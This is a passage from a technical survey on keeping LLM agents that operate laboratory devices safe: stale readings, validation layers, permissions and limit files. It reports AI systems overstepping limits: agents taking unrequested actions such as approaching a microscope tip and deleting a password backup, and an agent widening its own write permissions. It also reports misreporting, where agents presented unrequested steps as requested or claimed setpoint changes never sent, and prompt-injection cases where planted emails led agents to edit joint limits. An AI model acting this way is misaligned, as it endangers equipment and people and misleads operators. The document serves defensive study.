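Berman and colleagues asked models to walk the real Go2 once around a loop of office corridors, and every model failed. Sometimes a model wrongly concluded that the robot had turned into a corridor and gone well down it, so the next turn sent the robot the wrong way. One of the simulated tasks isolates the skill of tracking the robot's actual movement. The robot turns less far than commanded, and the model has to detect this in the next image and correct it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on that task but did worse at finding a way around invisible walls.

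An agent that is wrong about the state of a machine can build up a hazard. Suppose the stirrer in a reaction vessel has stopped and the agent, not knowing this, pumps in 10 mL of a feed that should react and release heat. The pump reports success, but the feed settles in a separate layer and hardly reacts. The agent sees no rise in temperature, concludes that the dose was too small and adds another 10 mL, then another. When someone restarts the stirrer, all 30 mL can react at once.

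Checking too early causes the opposite mistake. If the agent sets 65 °C and reads the thermometer a second later, it finds the ethanol still at 20 °C, may decide the command failed, and might then raise the setpoint. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* calls an observation premature if the agent makes it before the interface is ready for the next decision. For a slow physical process, the agent may need to wait minutes.

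### Keeping the picture current

The error bound is a rate multiplied by a delay, so engineers can lower it by reducing either one. Running the heater at a tenth of its power while the model computes would cut the 20-second error from 10 °C to 1 °C. A better option is to leave the fast adjustments to a controller. The command "hold 65 °C" does little harm if the agent's reading was old, because the controller takes its own readings many times while it heats. With "heat for ten more seconds" or "move 5 mm to the left", the whole error in the agent's reading ends up in the result. Zheng et al. divide the work similarly, with a fast module that carries out a stored plan and a slower one that monitors for changes and sends corrections.

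Where a decision does depend on a reading, the following safeguards apply in the order in which a command meets them.

One safeguard is to give each reading a time stamp, which records when the sensor took it, and an expiry time, after which no command may rely on it. The expiry depends on how soon the device could reach its limit. If a vessel heats by 0.5 °C per second and its limit is 65 °C, a reading of 60 °C is good for 10 seconds and a reading of 64 °C for 2 seconds. Software has to enforce the expiry, since a model may have no measure of how long its own answer took. The time stamp must also come from the measurement itself. If a driver stores the last value and stamps it afresh at each request, an hour-old temperature will look new.

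The driver itself should take a second reading just before the write. If the model takes the reading and then needs another 8 seconds to issue the command, the temperature can move a further 4 °C. A driver that reads and writes within a tenth of a second limits the error to 0.05 °C. However, *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a command labelled "read" may use up material or expose a specimen to light, so it can't always be repeated freely.

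In a conditional command, the agent sends its assumptions along with its request. For example, it may ask the driver to heat for ten seconds only if the temperature is between 59 and 61 °C and the heater is in remote mode. At 70 °C, the driver rejects the command and returns the current reading so the agent can decide again. For modes and other settings that don't change gradually, the driver can keep a counter that goes up whenever anyone changes something. The agent includes the last count it saw in its command, and the driver blocks the command if the count no longer matches. Changes that never reach the driver, such as a valve turned by hand, do not affect the counter.

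A device lock reserves the machine for one program at a time, so a second agent cannot change anything between the check and the end of the operation. The lock should expire so that a crashed agent does not block the machine indefinitely, and the emergency stop must work regardless of who holds the lock. After a lock expires, a delayed command from the previous holder may arrive when someone else has taken over. The driver can prevent this by numbering the locks and rejecting commands that carry an old number. A software lock does not stop a person from using the front panel unless the device also disables its buttons.

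**A second, independent sensor** is the main defence against the slipped thermometer, because fresh readings from a faulty sensor are still wrong. The second sensor should work differently, for example by measuring infrared radiation from the vessel's wall, since two probes in the same holder can slip out together. If the two sensors disagree by more than a set amount, the heater should switch off, because neither the agent nor the driver can determine which is right. At Tetsuwan, a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent, the kind of evidence that Claude lacked at Genentech.

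Before the command runs, the agent or the driver records what should happen and by when, so that the result can be checked. A minute at full power should warm the ethanol by about 30 °C. If the thermometer shows almost no change, the heater may have failed or the probe may be out of the liquid, and in either case the heating should stop. Zhu and Cai argue that such a check must compare the observed state with the objective, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. QuEra's laser script failed five trials and did not falsely report success in any of them. The same check helps when a reply gets lost, because the agent reads the liquid level before it decides whether to pump again.

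There is little public evidence on how well these safeguards work with language-model agents. Zhu and Cai reviewed the literature up to August 2026 and found stronger evidence that agents have gained new ways to act than evidence that anyone can verify the results or recover from failures. In the Carnegie Mellon pilot, the system blocked all six induced faults, such as a missing plate, before any device moved, but the pilot did not test a change that occurs while the model is still deciding. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* calls for separate tests of stale state, with the number of attempts reported alongside the failures.

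## Actions nobody asked for and limits changed by the agent

An agent can read a machine correctly, send a valid value and still do something nobody requested. Suppose the chemist asks only for the temperature of the ethanol vessel. The agent reports 20 °C and then sets the heater to 65 °C, because heating was the next step last time. The command is well formed and below the 70 °C process limit, so a check on format and range lets it through, even if the chemist is about to open the vessel.

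Such actions come about in three ways:

- The agent adds steps of its own to the task.
- The agent reads text that someone has planted, for example in an email or a web page, and follows it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- The agent edits the configuration that defines the limits, for instance by changing the vessel's 70 °C to 170 °C. It may do this on its own initiative or because planted text led it to.

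Some unrequested steps are acceptable. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action overeager only if the request does not authorise it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. By that definition, a request to heat a vessel would normally cover starting its stirrer, but not emptying the vessel next to it.

### AFMBench and "sleepwalking"

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. The tip sits on a small flexible arm, the cantilever, and bringing it carelessly toward the surface can ruin the tip or the sample. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of such a microscope and set them 100 tasks, called AFMBench.

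The system's planner passes each request to one of two agents: one that looks up sample code for the microscope, adapts it and runs it, and one that improves and analyses images. Of the 100 tasks, 56 were basic, such as setting the image width to 150 nm or withdrawing the tip, and 44 were more complex, such as capturing an image with given settings and calculating the height of its highest point. Sixty-six tasks involved the agent that operates the microscope, and most of the rest used saved images.

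The team ran every task three times with each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now history. Researchers checked the results in the microscope's software and in the logs, and gave half marks for partly correct work. GPT-4o, the best of the four, scored 65%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 32.8%. The published error rates for GPT-4o correspond to these counts:

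| Type of error | What went wrong | GPT-4o, out of 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | The code failed or did not do the job | 65 (21.7%) |
| Instruction adherence | The agent departed from the request, for example by adding steps | 17 (5.7%) |
| Agent selection | The planner picked the wrong agent | 4 (1.3%) |
| Tool selection | The agent picked the wrong tool | 1 (0.3%) |

The other models failed between 51.6% and 66.6% of their trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common mistake was giving a task to the wrong agent.

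Errors of instruction adherence are the smaller problem by number, but they include the unrequested movements. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, the preprint of the same study, print the log of the clearest case. The user asked the agent to change the cantilever type in the software. The agent did so with a few lines of code. It then looked up how to bring the tip to the surface and did that, and finally looked up how to scan and started a scan. Its last message listed all three actions as if the user had requested them. (The preprint also puts this type of error at 15%, which does not fit its own total of 29%.)

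The team calls this behaviour sleepwalking and suggests that the agent acted from memory instead of following the request. The agent's standing instructions described image capture as setting the parameters, approaching the tip if directed to, and then scanning. The agent seems to have started on the first step and continued through the routine, ignoring the words "if directed", which is a simpler explanation than the team's. If so, any stored procedure can prompt extra steps, including the reusable instructions that laboratories now write for their agents.

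As a safeguard, Mandal and colleagues did not give the agent documentation for critical operations, such as factory calibration and laser alignment, where a small coding error could seriously damage the microscope. This made a dangerous call less likely but did not block it, because the agent's code still ran directly on the local computer. Withholding the documentation would not have prevented the unrequested approach, since moving the tip counts as a general operation. The team considered having a person review risky actions but decided against it because waiting for reviews would slow the experiments.

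### Later evidence on added steps

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026), from the microscope maker Zeiss, covers 1,949 runs of agents for X-ray microscopes, using five models from 2025. Systems with two agents exceeded their caps on time or number of calls more often than systems with one. Johnson and Abshire link this to the AFMBench finding that agents keep acting after the task is effectively complete. That is plausible, but two agents also need extra calls to coordinate, so a run can exceed its cap without any unrequested action.

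The scanning tunnelling microscope experiments described earlier are more encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each prepared a usable tip with no human messages after the start. Cheng and colleagues report that in another run, an agent found no clean surface, stopped, and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip, which it could not do itself. However, these were only a few runs, and unlike AFMBench, the team did not count unrequested steps.

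More data are available on agents that work only on computers. Qu and colleagues gave coding agents harmless requests in 500 scenarios. In one, the user asked for a folder to be tidied, and three of four agents also deleted the only backup of some passwords. Agents also repeatedly rewrote configuration that the user never mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios with the agent program Claude Code but in 1.1% with OpenHands, which often stops to ask. Since the model was the same, the agent program accounts for most of that gap.

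Stating the scope of the task also helped. In a smaller set of 76 paired scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 15.8% when the request left out what it authorised and in 3.9% when the request spelled it out. For another model, Qu and colleagues found that the effect shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when they varied the scenarios more widely. The chemist at the ethanol vessel could easily add "and change nothing" to a request to read the temperature, but the model may still not follow that instruction.

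### Planted text

The model receives the user's request, tool results and opened documents in the same context. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes indirect prompt injection to the lack of a reliable way to separate instructions from data in that context. A sentence in a document can therefore influence the model in the same way as a sentence from the user.

An agent that operates devices reads text from outside the laboratory, such as manuals, emails and vendor notices, as well as messages from the device's own software. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), which describes an agent for trapped-ion experiments, includes harmful text in logs and error messages among the threats the system must withstand. The system's designers assume that the agent means no harm but may still produce an unsafe command after reading such text,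 so they send every call through a filter that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent also reads the plain-language tags in a Model Hardware Standard driver, so a false tag could presumably mislead it too.

### ArmedAgent

In November 2026, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, published ArmedAgent, a test of coding agents that control a robot arm. It has 36 tasks in five scenarios, including an office and a laboratory. They ran three OpenAI models in the agent program Codex, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, which makes five settings. Almost all the runs took place in a simulator. Only one of the test's three categories concerns actions that nobody asked for:

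- In the robustness tasks, the user makes an ordinary request, but the scene makes it dangerous. The user asks for a wipe-down, for example, and the cloth is wet and the object is a power strip.
- In the malicious-use tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as a hateful drawing.
- In the indirect-injection tasks, the request is harmless, but the agent has to read material that contains planted text.

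Sun and Zhang report percentages, so the table gives the whole-number counts of unsafe outcomes that match them. In three settings, the percentages match a count only if one malicious-use task is missing.

| Setting | Robustness | Malicious use | Indirect injection | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 27 of 36 (75%) |
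| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | 33 of 35 (94%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17 of 17 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 11 | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 of 17 | 5 of 7 | 9 of 11 | 28 of 35 (80%) |

No agent refused a task, and none explained the risk and waited for confirmation. Planted text worked in nine or ten of the eleven cases in every setting, so the results in that column differ by at most one task.

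The test is small and covers one company's models in one agent program. The team also ran five tasks on a real arm with GPT-6 Astra, once each, and the agent produced the harmful outcome every time. In three tasks it made offensive drawings on a whiteboard, and in the other two it wetted a bare computer memory module. None of the tasks involved planted text. One of the memory-module trials is hard to interpret. According to the main text, the user asked the agent to carry a cup of water past the module, but according to the caption, the user asked it to pour the liquid onto the circuit board, in which case the user requested the damage.

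Other work suggests that the refusal rate is not zero in every set-up. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five dangerous requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. When users asked in text for instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When six of the models controlled a real two-armed robot by choosing where its grippers should go, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot's joints directly, it refused half of the requests to put a screwdriver into a toaster, because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool.

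Refusals in chat are still a poor guide to how a model behaves when it controls a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all of these requests in text and none on the real robot. Telling the models what the objects were made no difference in simulation, which suggests that failing to recognise objects is only part of the cause. Sun and colleagues also found that only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started to move, so the models seem to check for danger only once, at the start. That check would miss a hazard that appears halfway through a task or a planted instruction that the agent reads at step ten.

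### Are more capable models less safe?

Sun and Zhang note that GPT-6 Astra's share of unsafe outcomes rose from 72% to 94% with more reasoning effort, and they conclude that gains in capability translate directly into larger risk unless safety awareness keeps pace. The figures support less than that. Let r be the share of dangerous tasks on which an agent stops, and c the share of the remaining tasks that it manages to carry out. The share of unsafe outcomes is then

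unsafe = (1 − r) × c.

In ArmedAgent, r, the share of dangerous tasks at which the agent stopped, was zero, so the share with unsafe outcomes equals c, the share of attempted tasks that the agent completed. At low effort, Astra avoided harm in ten tasks because it tried and failed, perhaps by dropping the cloth. An agent with c = 0.95 that stopped at half of the dangerous tasks would reach an unsafe outcome in 47.5% of them, well below the clumsier agent's 72%.

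The evidence on whether r rises or falls with capability is mixed at worst. On the real robot, GPT-6 Astra refused some requests, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol refused none. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents 30 computer-security tasks whose goal they could reach only by breaking the stated scope. In that test, which involved no physical devices, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on keeping to the scope.

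The practical risk for a laboratory is upgrading the model without changing anything else. If the old agent caused no damage only because it was clumsy, a more skilful one that stops just as rarely will cause some.

### Why an edited limit is worse than one bad command

One of the ArmedAgent tasks concerns the file that sets how far each joint of the arm may turn. An email with false information led the agent to cut one joint's limit from 320 to 40 degrees. Sun and Zhang count such an attack as successful once the file has changed, even if the arm has not moved, because the change outlasts the run. In slightly simplified notation, the machine's next state is

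s′ = T(s, a, θ),

where s is the present state, a is the command and θ is the configuration. A bad command changes a once. An edited limit changes θ, which then applies to every later command until someone notices and restores it.

Suppose an agent has raised the ethanol vessel's process limit from 70 to 170 °C. The ethanol doesn't overheat that day, because the chemist's setpoint is 65 °C. But if one run in a hundred contains a mistaken setpoint between the old limit and the new one, the chance that at least one of the next 200 runs overheats the ethanol is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The original limit would have blocked all of these setpoints. The mistake could come from a different agent, a script or a person who trusts the limit, and the log will contain no refused command to warn anyone.

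In the published example, the arm only loses part of its reach, but lowering a limit can be dangerous on other devices. A false cap on a cooling pump's flow, for instance, could cause a runaway reaction. An agent might also be less suspicious of text that asks it to lower a limit than of text that asks it to raise one.

Agents also loosen restrictions when no attacker is involved. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes an agent given the ordinary task of creating a file. The agent gave itself permission to write anywhere in the user's home directory and then wrote there.

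### Keeping limit files out of the agent's reach

The direct remedy is to keep the limits where the agent can read them but cannot change them. Forbidding changes in the prompt is a weak substitute, because planted text reaches the model by the same route. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* describes a system in which software rejects any attempt by the agent to loosen the settings on a short list, including where it may write, which commands it may not run and who may send it messages. Without the last restriction, a message could lead the agent to accept more senders. The agent can still change all other settings, including those that enable new tools, so such a list needs review whenever a laboratory connects a new device.

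Marking the file as read-only does not stop an agent that controls the surrounding folder from deleting or replacing it, according to *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026). In the paper's test, stronger operating-system protections blocked every kind of change, including updates that the owner had approved. The agent's ability to run code needs as much attention as its file tools. The X-ray system *EAA* can run its coding tools in a container, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), which describes an agent that monitors developing fruit flies, states that safeguards within the model do not replace operating-system permissions, though its prototype still gives the agent broad rights on the local machine.

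A cleaner arrangement puts the limits and the software that enforces them under a separate account or on a separate computer, and makes that software the only path to the device. In *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab*, Leutner, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an agent system along these lines around a commercial microscope for magnetic materials. A fixed configuration bounds the values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths, and code the agent writes has to pass the same check as its direct commands. The limits protected the instrument, but in one run a pulse within them wiped out the magnetic patterns the agent was trying to shape, and the agent had to create them again.

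Locking settings takes away some of an agent's autonomy. Cheng and colleagues had disabled their agent's control of the motor's drive voltage for safety, so when the motor jammed, the operator had to raise the voltage from 170 to 180 volts. When a limit needs to change, the agent can propose a new value and explain why, and a person can enter it from an account that the agent cannot use. The software that enforces the limits can also compare the limits file with a protected copy before each run and block the run if they differ.

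## Checking each command against limits

Once the limits are out of the agent's reach, software has to apply them to every command. A validation layer does this from a position between the agent and the device. It refuses any command that breaks a stated rule, whether the cause was a slip, a bad calculation or planted text. For the ethanol vessel, the checks could run in this order:

1. Known command: `set_temperature` is on the list of commands, but an invented `vent_vessel` is not.
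2. Permission: this agent may change this heater. An agent that the chemist asked only for a reading would have permission to read and nothing else.
3. Type: the value is a number, not a word such as "warm".
4. Unit: the value is in degrees Celsius.
5. Range: the value lies within the process limit.
6. Rate of change: the new value is not too far from the last one.
7. Current state: the heater is in remote mode, the stirrer is running and the temperature reading is fresh.
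8. Joint conditions: the new value is safe in combination with the other settings.

Checks 1 to 5 need only the command, the agent's permissions and the limits file. The rest also need readings or a record of earlier commands, so they can give the wrong result if that information is out of date.

The wording of a limit check can determine whether it catches an invalid value. Many programming languages have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), which counts as numeric but makes every comparison false. A rule written as "refuse if the setpoint is above 70" therefore lets NaN through. Rewriting it as "accept only if the setpoint is at most 70" stops it.

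*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a layer of this kind at a Korean plant that dries and conditions the air for a test chamber. The layer checks whether the agent may change the named setpoint in the current run, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. It then applies limits on the size of each step, the change per hour, the total change and the waiting time between changes. If a command passes, the layer writes the value and reads it back. It logs every command, including those it refuses.

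Units are harder to check than ranges. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a protocol for small devices in which each parameter's definition includes its unit, for example "percent, 0 to 100". The model can read the unit before it makes a call, but the call still contains a bare number, so unit errors remain possible, although Yang says the definition eliminates a whole class of them. Suppose the chemist wants 68 °F, which is 20 °C, and the agent overlooks the label and sends 68. The value is below 70, so it passes the range check, and the vessel heats to 68 °C. A stricter design requires the agent to send the unit with every value, so that software can convert "68 °F" or refuse it. This still fails if the agent sends "68 °C" by mistake.

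### Three rules for the vessel

Let S be the requested setpoint, S₀ the present setpoint, Δt the minutes since the last accepted change, T the measured temperature and F the feed rate in mL per minute. The rules are:

- S ≤ 70 °C
- |S − S₀| ≤ 5 °C × min(Δt, 1)
- if T > 60 °C, then F ≤ 10 mL per minute

The "min" in the second rule prevents any single change from exceeding 5 °C. Without it, this rule would let an agent that had waited an hour raise the setpoint by 300 °C in one step. The rule still limits only the average rate, since the heater at full power covers 5 °C in ten seconds and then holds. A reaction that needs a smooth ramp therefore needs a controller that changes the temperature gradually. The command that switches the heater off should be exempt, or the layer could block an emergency stop for being too abrupt.

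Suppose the vessel and its setpoint are both at 62 °C, the last change was two minutes ago and the feed is running at 5 mL per minute. The table shows the results of checking four commands, each against this starting state.

| Command | Setpoint at most 70 °C | Change at most 5 °C | Feed at most 10 above 60 °C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 65 °C | Passes | 3 °C, passes | Feed stays at 5, passes | Accepted |
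| Set 72 °C | Fails | 10 °C, fails | Passes | Refused |
| Set 69 °C | Passes | 7 °C, fails | Passes | Refused |
| Feed 25 mL per minute | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fails | Refused |

The last command contains the misplaced decimal from earlier, 25 in place of 2.5. The layer stops it only because the vessel is hot, and would allow it at 20 °C.

The third rule also has a gap. Suppose the vessel is at 58 °C with the feed at 50 mL per minute, and the agent requests 62 °C. All three rules allow this because the temperature is still below 60 °C. A minute later the vessel is above 60 °C with five times the permitted feed, and the layer has received no new command that it could refuse. Replacing T with the larger of T and S fixes this case because the layer then refuses 62 °C until the agent has lowered the feed. The change doesn't help if the feed's own reaction warms the vessel past 60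 °C. A layer that acts only on commands cannot respond to that, so the vessel also needs a hardware interlock.

When the effects of commands add up, the layer has to keep a running total. For a vessel with room for 150 mL, the rule is V + v ≤ 150 mL, where V is the volume pumped so far and v is the next dose. If each dose is 50 mL, the layer refuses the fourth. The total has to survive a software restart, or a crash would reset it to zero with the vessel full. Zhu and Cai describe the general problem that each call in a sequence can be permitted while the overall result is not.

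Some conditions that combine several values can be written into the tool's schema. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation fund that now holds MCP, gives the example of a bank-transfer tool that accepts either internal account numbers or international wire details, but never a mixture. Such a schema covers only the parameters of one call, so it cannot express the feed rule, which depends on a thermometer reading.

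All these rules have to run as code. *APEXA*, the system for X-ray data, can also move motors, and its developers tested their motor rules as a prompt and as code, using 50 dangerous requests and four models. When the rules were a prompt of about 700 tokens (word fragments), 15 of 200 trials produced an unsafe command, and nine of those commands were single moves that were too large. When five checks in the motor server enforced the rules, no trial produced an unsafe command. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the test counted violations of the same rules that the code enforces, and the motors were simulated. The 15 failures are more informative, because each of the four models sometimes broke limits stated in its prompt.

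### Refusing or clamping

Instead of refusing a value outside the limits, software can clamp it, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value. A request for 90 °C becomes 70 °C. This keeps the work moving, but it can turn a mistake into the most extreme command the rules allow. If the chemist wants 72 °F and the agent sends 72 °C, a refusal leaves the vessel at 20 °C. Clamping heats it to 70 °C, 48 degrees above what the chemist wanted. (The rate rule would slow the climb but not stop it if the agent kept asking.)

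Silent clamping also gives the agent a false record. Suppose the agent requests 90 °C and the controller reduces the setting to 70 °C but returns "success". The agent then plans for 90 °C. When the thermometer stays at 70 °C, nothing in the record points to the limit, so the agent may attribute the reading to a weak heater or a faulty sensor. If it calculates a reaction time for 90 °C, it will stop the reaction too early.

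Two cases suggest what would happen, although neither involved clamping. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the control software on a machine that deposits thin metal films accepted one badly formed command, discarded it and logged nothing, so the caller believed that a power supply was on when it was off. At the Korean plant, an agent reported five setpoint changes over three hours but had sent no commands. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to a problem with the plant.

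Clamping a command to the nearest allowed value is reasonable when a machine needs a continuous stream of commands and missing one would be dangerous, as with a robot keeping its balance. The reply should then give the requested value, the applied value and the reason for the change, for example "requested 90 °C, applied 70 °C, limit for ethanol". For a setpoint that changes a few times an hour, refusing an out-of-range command is simpler and safer.

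### Errors that the agent can use

A refusal is useful only if the model receives the explanation. In older versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), some clients handled invalid arguments themselves and never passed the error message to the model. According to MCP's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the coding tool Cursor would typically send a request containing a past date three times without changing it, because the model wasn't told why it had failed. The protocol now treats such errors as tool results, which go back to the model.

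The X-ray microscopy system *EAA* (Experiment Automation Agents) has hard checks, for instance on motor positions, that return an error the agent can use to revise its call.

EAA enforces the order of steps less strictly. In one demonstration, an agent running on GPT-5 focused the microscope by moving a lens, starting at −200 mm and trying eight positions until it settled near −193.5 mm. It was supposed to scan a line, move the lens and then take an image. At the first position, the line scan showed no peak because the image was so blurred, so the agent scanned again. The software warned that this was out of order but let the agent continue, which was right in this case. A warning is suitable for a rule about good procedure, but a motor limit needs a refusal because the agent can ignore a warning. *EAA* gives no figures on how often agents correct themselves after a hard refusal.

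The wording of an error affects what the agent does next. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026), an agent tried to tilt a simulated microscope stage to 95°. The software returned the error "alpha_deg must be ≤ 80" and sent nothing to the stage. The agent reported this to the operator and proposed an angle within the range. That message gives the parameter and the limit, which is enough when an operator is there to decide, but an agent working alone might just use 80°. For the vessel, a better message would be "72 °C refused: limit 70 °C because the vessel holds ethanol; check the unit and the recipe before trying again".

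Joo and Kim tested how agents behave when refusals are their only source of information about the limits. They told the agents the goal, such as a warmer chamber, but not which setpoint they could change or by how much. Over 14 runs, mostly with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the layer refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen of these were for a setpoint that was off limits for the run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. In 11 of the 15, the agent tried to change the chilled water setpoint, following the plant's documentation, which recommends adjusting it together with the permitted setpoint.

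Many agents recovered quickly from a refusal. One was refused when it tried to use the drying rotor, and ten seconds later it raised the permitted humidity setpoint. The agents reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs. In another run, an agent that had used up its total allowance kept asking for more, and the test software ended the run after five refusals in a row. Any validation layer should have a cap like this, because repeated refusals usually mean that the agent has misunderstood something. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) uses one for a mobile robot. Its software checks that the robot will have a set clearance in a range of directions when it arrives. If it won't, the software asks the model for a new move, and it stops asking after a fixed number of failures.

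### The Device Context Protocol experiment

Yang designed the Device Context Protocol for devices with too little memory to run MCP. A program on the host computer, called the bridge, keeps a manifest for each device that lists the device's commands, the unit and range of each parameter, and the permission each command requires. The agent holds a signed token that names its permissions and expires after a set time. The bridge checks the token and the parameters before it sends anything to the device. The device normally doesn't check tokens itself and accepts messages as if the bridge had already checked them, so a program that can reach the device directly bypasses all the checks.

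To test the bridge, Yang offered five models three functions of a smart lamp: set the brightness, set a text label and reboot. The models were DeepSeek V3, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, GLM-4-32B and MiniMax M2.5. Each received 60 adversarial prompts three times, ten prompts for each kind of error or attack:

- numbers outside the permitted range
- confused units
- the wrong type of data
- commands that do not exist
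- commands for which the agent has no permission
- planted instructions, adapted from seven templates in AgentDojo, an established security benchmark

Yang ran all 675 of the models' usable calls through four validators: the bridge, plain MCP, IoT-MCP (a version of MCP for small devices) and OpenAPI (a format for describing web services). Yang set up the OpenAPI validator with explicit ranges, text patterns and permissions.

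The models corrected most of the bad numbers before any validator was involved. Asked to set the brightness to 200, they overwhelmingly sent 100, and for "half" they sent 50. The bridge and OpenAPI each refused only 11% of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6% in the unit category, because most of the calls were already valid. A model that turns 200 into 100 is clamping, however, which has the drawbacks described above. For a lamp, 100 is probably what the user wanted, but for a heater, a request for 200 might be a sign that the user has the wrong recipe, and the correction would hide that mistake.

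The clearest difference was in the permission category, where the models called the reboot function 138 times. The bridge and OpenAPI refused every call, while plain MCP and IoT-MCP allowed every call. A reboot command has no numeric value to check against a range, so only a permission rule could have stopped it.

The planted instructions led to 160 calls. In seven, the model tried to reboot the lamp, and the permission rule caught all of them. In the other 153, the model tried to write the planted text into the lamp's label. The bridge refused 118 of these because the text was too long or contained forbidden characters, so it caught 125 of the 160 calls (78%) in total. OpenAPI did equally well, but the MCP validators caught only two calls.

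Much of that 78% comes from changes Yang made after a first round of 295 calls. In that round, the protocol had no way to limit the length or content of text, so every planted label passed. The bridge refused 30% of the calls in this category, and OpenAPI refused 50%. Yang then added the two missing constraints in 12 lines of code, and the bridge matched OpenAPI on the same calls. Running real model output through a validator evidently exposes gaps that its designer overlooked. However, Yang fitted the rules to these attacks, so other attacks could succeed more often.

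The comparison is somewhat unfair to MCP. OpenAPI is an ordinary web format, and it tied with the bridge because Yang had written suitable rules for it. An MCP server can have such rules too, and dos Reis and Dravid put numeric ranges into theirs. The July 2026 specification from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, published after Yang's test, also lets a server list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, though the server still has to refuse calls to hidden tools. The 138 reboots happened because the protocol left permissions optional and nobody had added them.

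A lamp is also an easy device to protect. Any brightness from 0 to 100% is safe at any time, so the test involved no rates of change, machine states or joint conditions, which cause most of the difficulty at the vessel. The models never received the refusals, so there is no evidence of how they would have responded. Yang did not test the leading closed models. The checks added almost no delay, with a round trip to the device taking 15.60 milliseconds with them and 15.59 without.

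### Rules in the machine's own control software

Penkov and colleagues put the checks deeper in the system, in the control application of a machine that makes X-ray mirrors by depositing thin layers of ruthenium and carbon on glass. An agent running on Claude wrote the machine's recipes and submitted them through an MCP server with 17 tools. The server only forwards calls to the control application. Human operators use the same application, so an interlock that blocks a button on their panel also blocks the same action by the agent.

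Each access key has one of three levels. "Read" covers 12 tools for inspecting the machine, "Recipe" adds four for checking, uploading, starting and aborting recipes, and "Manual" adds one for direct device commands. The laboratory can cap the level of all keys, and when a command arrives, the application checks it against the key again. The agent had a Recipe key, so it could switch devices only through a recipe. While a recipe is running, the application accepts no manual commands from anyone.

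This arrangement leaves the agent no path around the rules, but the rules cover only the machine. Penkov and colleagues state that their safety layer "has no model of the deposition process". Limits on how fast the power may rise, how thick a layer may be and how long a run may last exist only in a written document, which the operator applies. Three errors passed every check:

- The machine ran a complete recipe with no glass plate in the holder, which the operator had forgotten to load and no sensor detects.
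- A recipe that the validator passed with no findings produced layer pairs about 20% too thick, because the laboratory's figure for the carbon deposition rate was out of date.
- The agent applied a ruthenium rate measured on very thin layers to a thick base layer, which came out at about 13 nanometres when the plan called for 19.7.

Measurements of the finished mirrors exposed the two thickness errors, and a same-day thickness check exposed the empty holder. The agent then used the measurements to correct its recipe, and the error in the pairs' thickness fell to 2.26% and then to 0.79%. These mistakes wasted time and material, but a recipe for the ethanol vessel that was 20% too hot could do more harm.

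The validator had faults. It mistook punctuation inside comments for commands and did not check parameter names, so a recipe passed with a wrong name that then stopped the first run on the real machine. The study deserves credit for listing 16 such defects, especially because Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. Nobody has yet deliberately tried to break the safety layer.

### Who writes the limits, and how to test them

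A check is only as good as its limits. If the limits file gives 170 °C for the vessel, the layer will enforce 170 °C even if that is too hot. For this reason, dos Reis and Dravid call their range checks "bounded execution" rather than safety. Their software allows any tilt from −80° to 80°, whatever sample is on the stage.

Setting a limit takes knowledge from several people. The manufacturer knows what the heater can withstand, the chemist knows what is in the vessel, and the programmer who writes the tool may know neither. Du and colleagues make the tool's developers responsible for the limits unless the firmware or control library already enforces them, and they add a cap on how often an agent may send commands. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes a software framework used at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley.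 Each facility's staff can set a range for each control channel and list the channels that an agent may or may not write to, without changing the framework's code.

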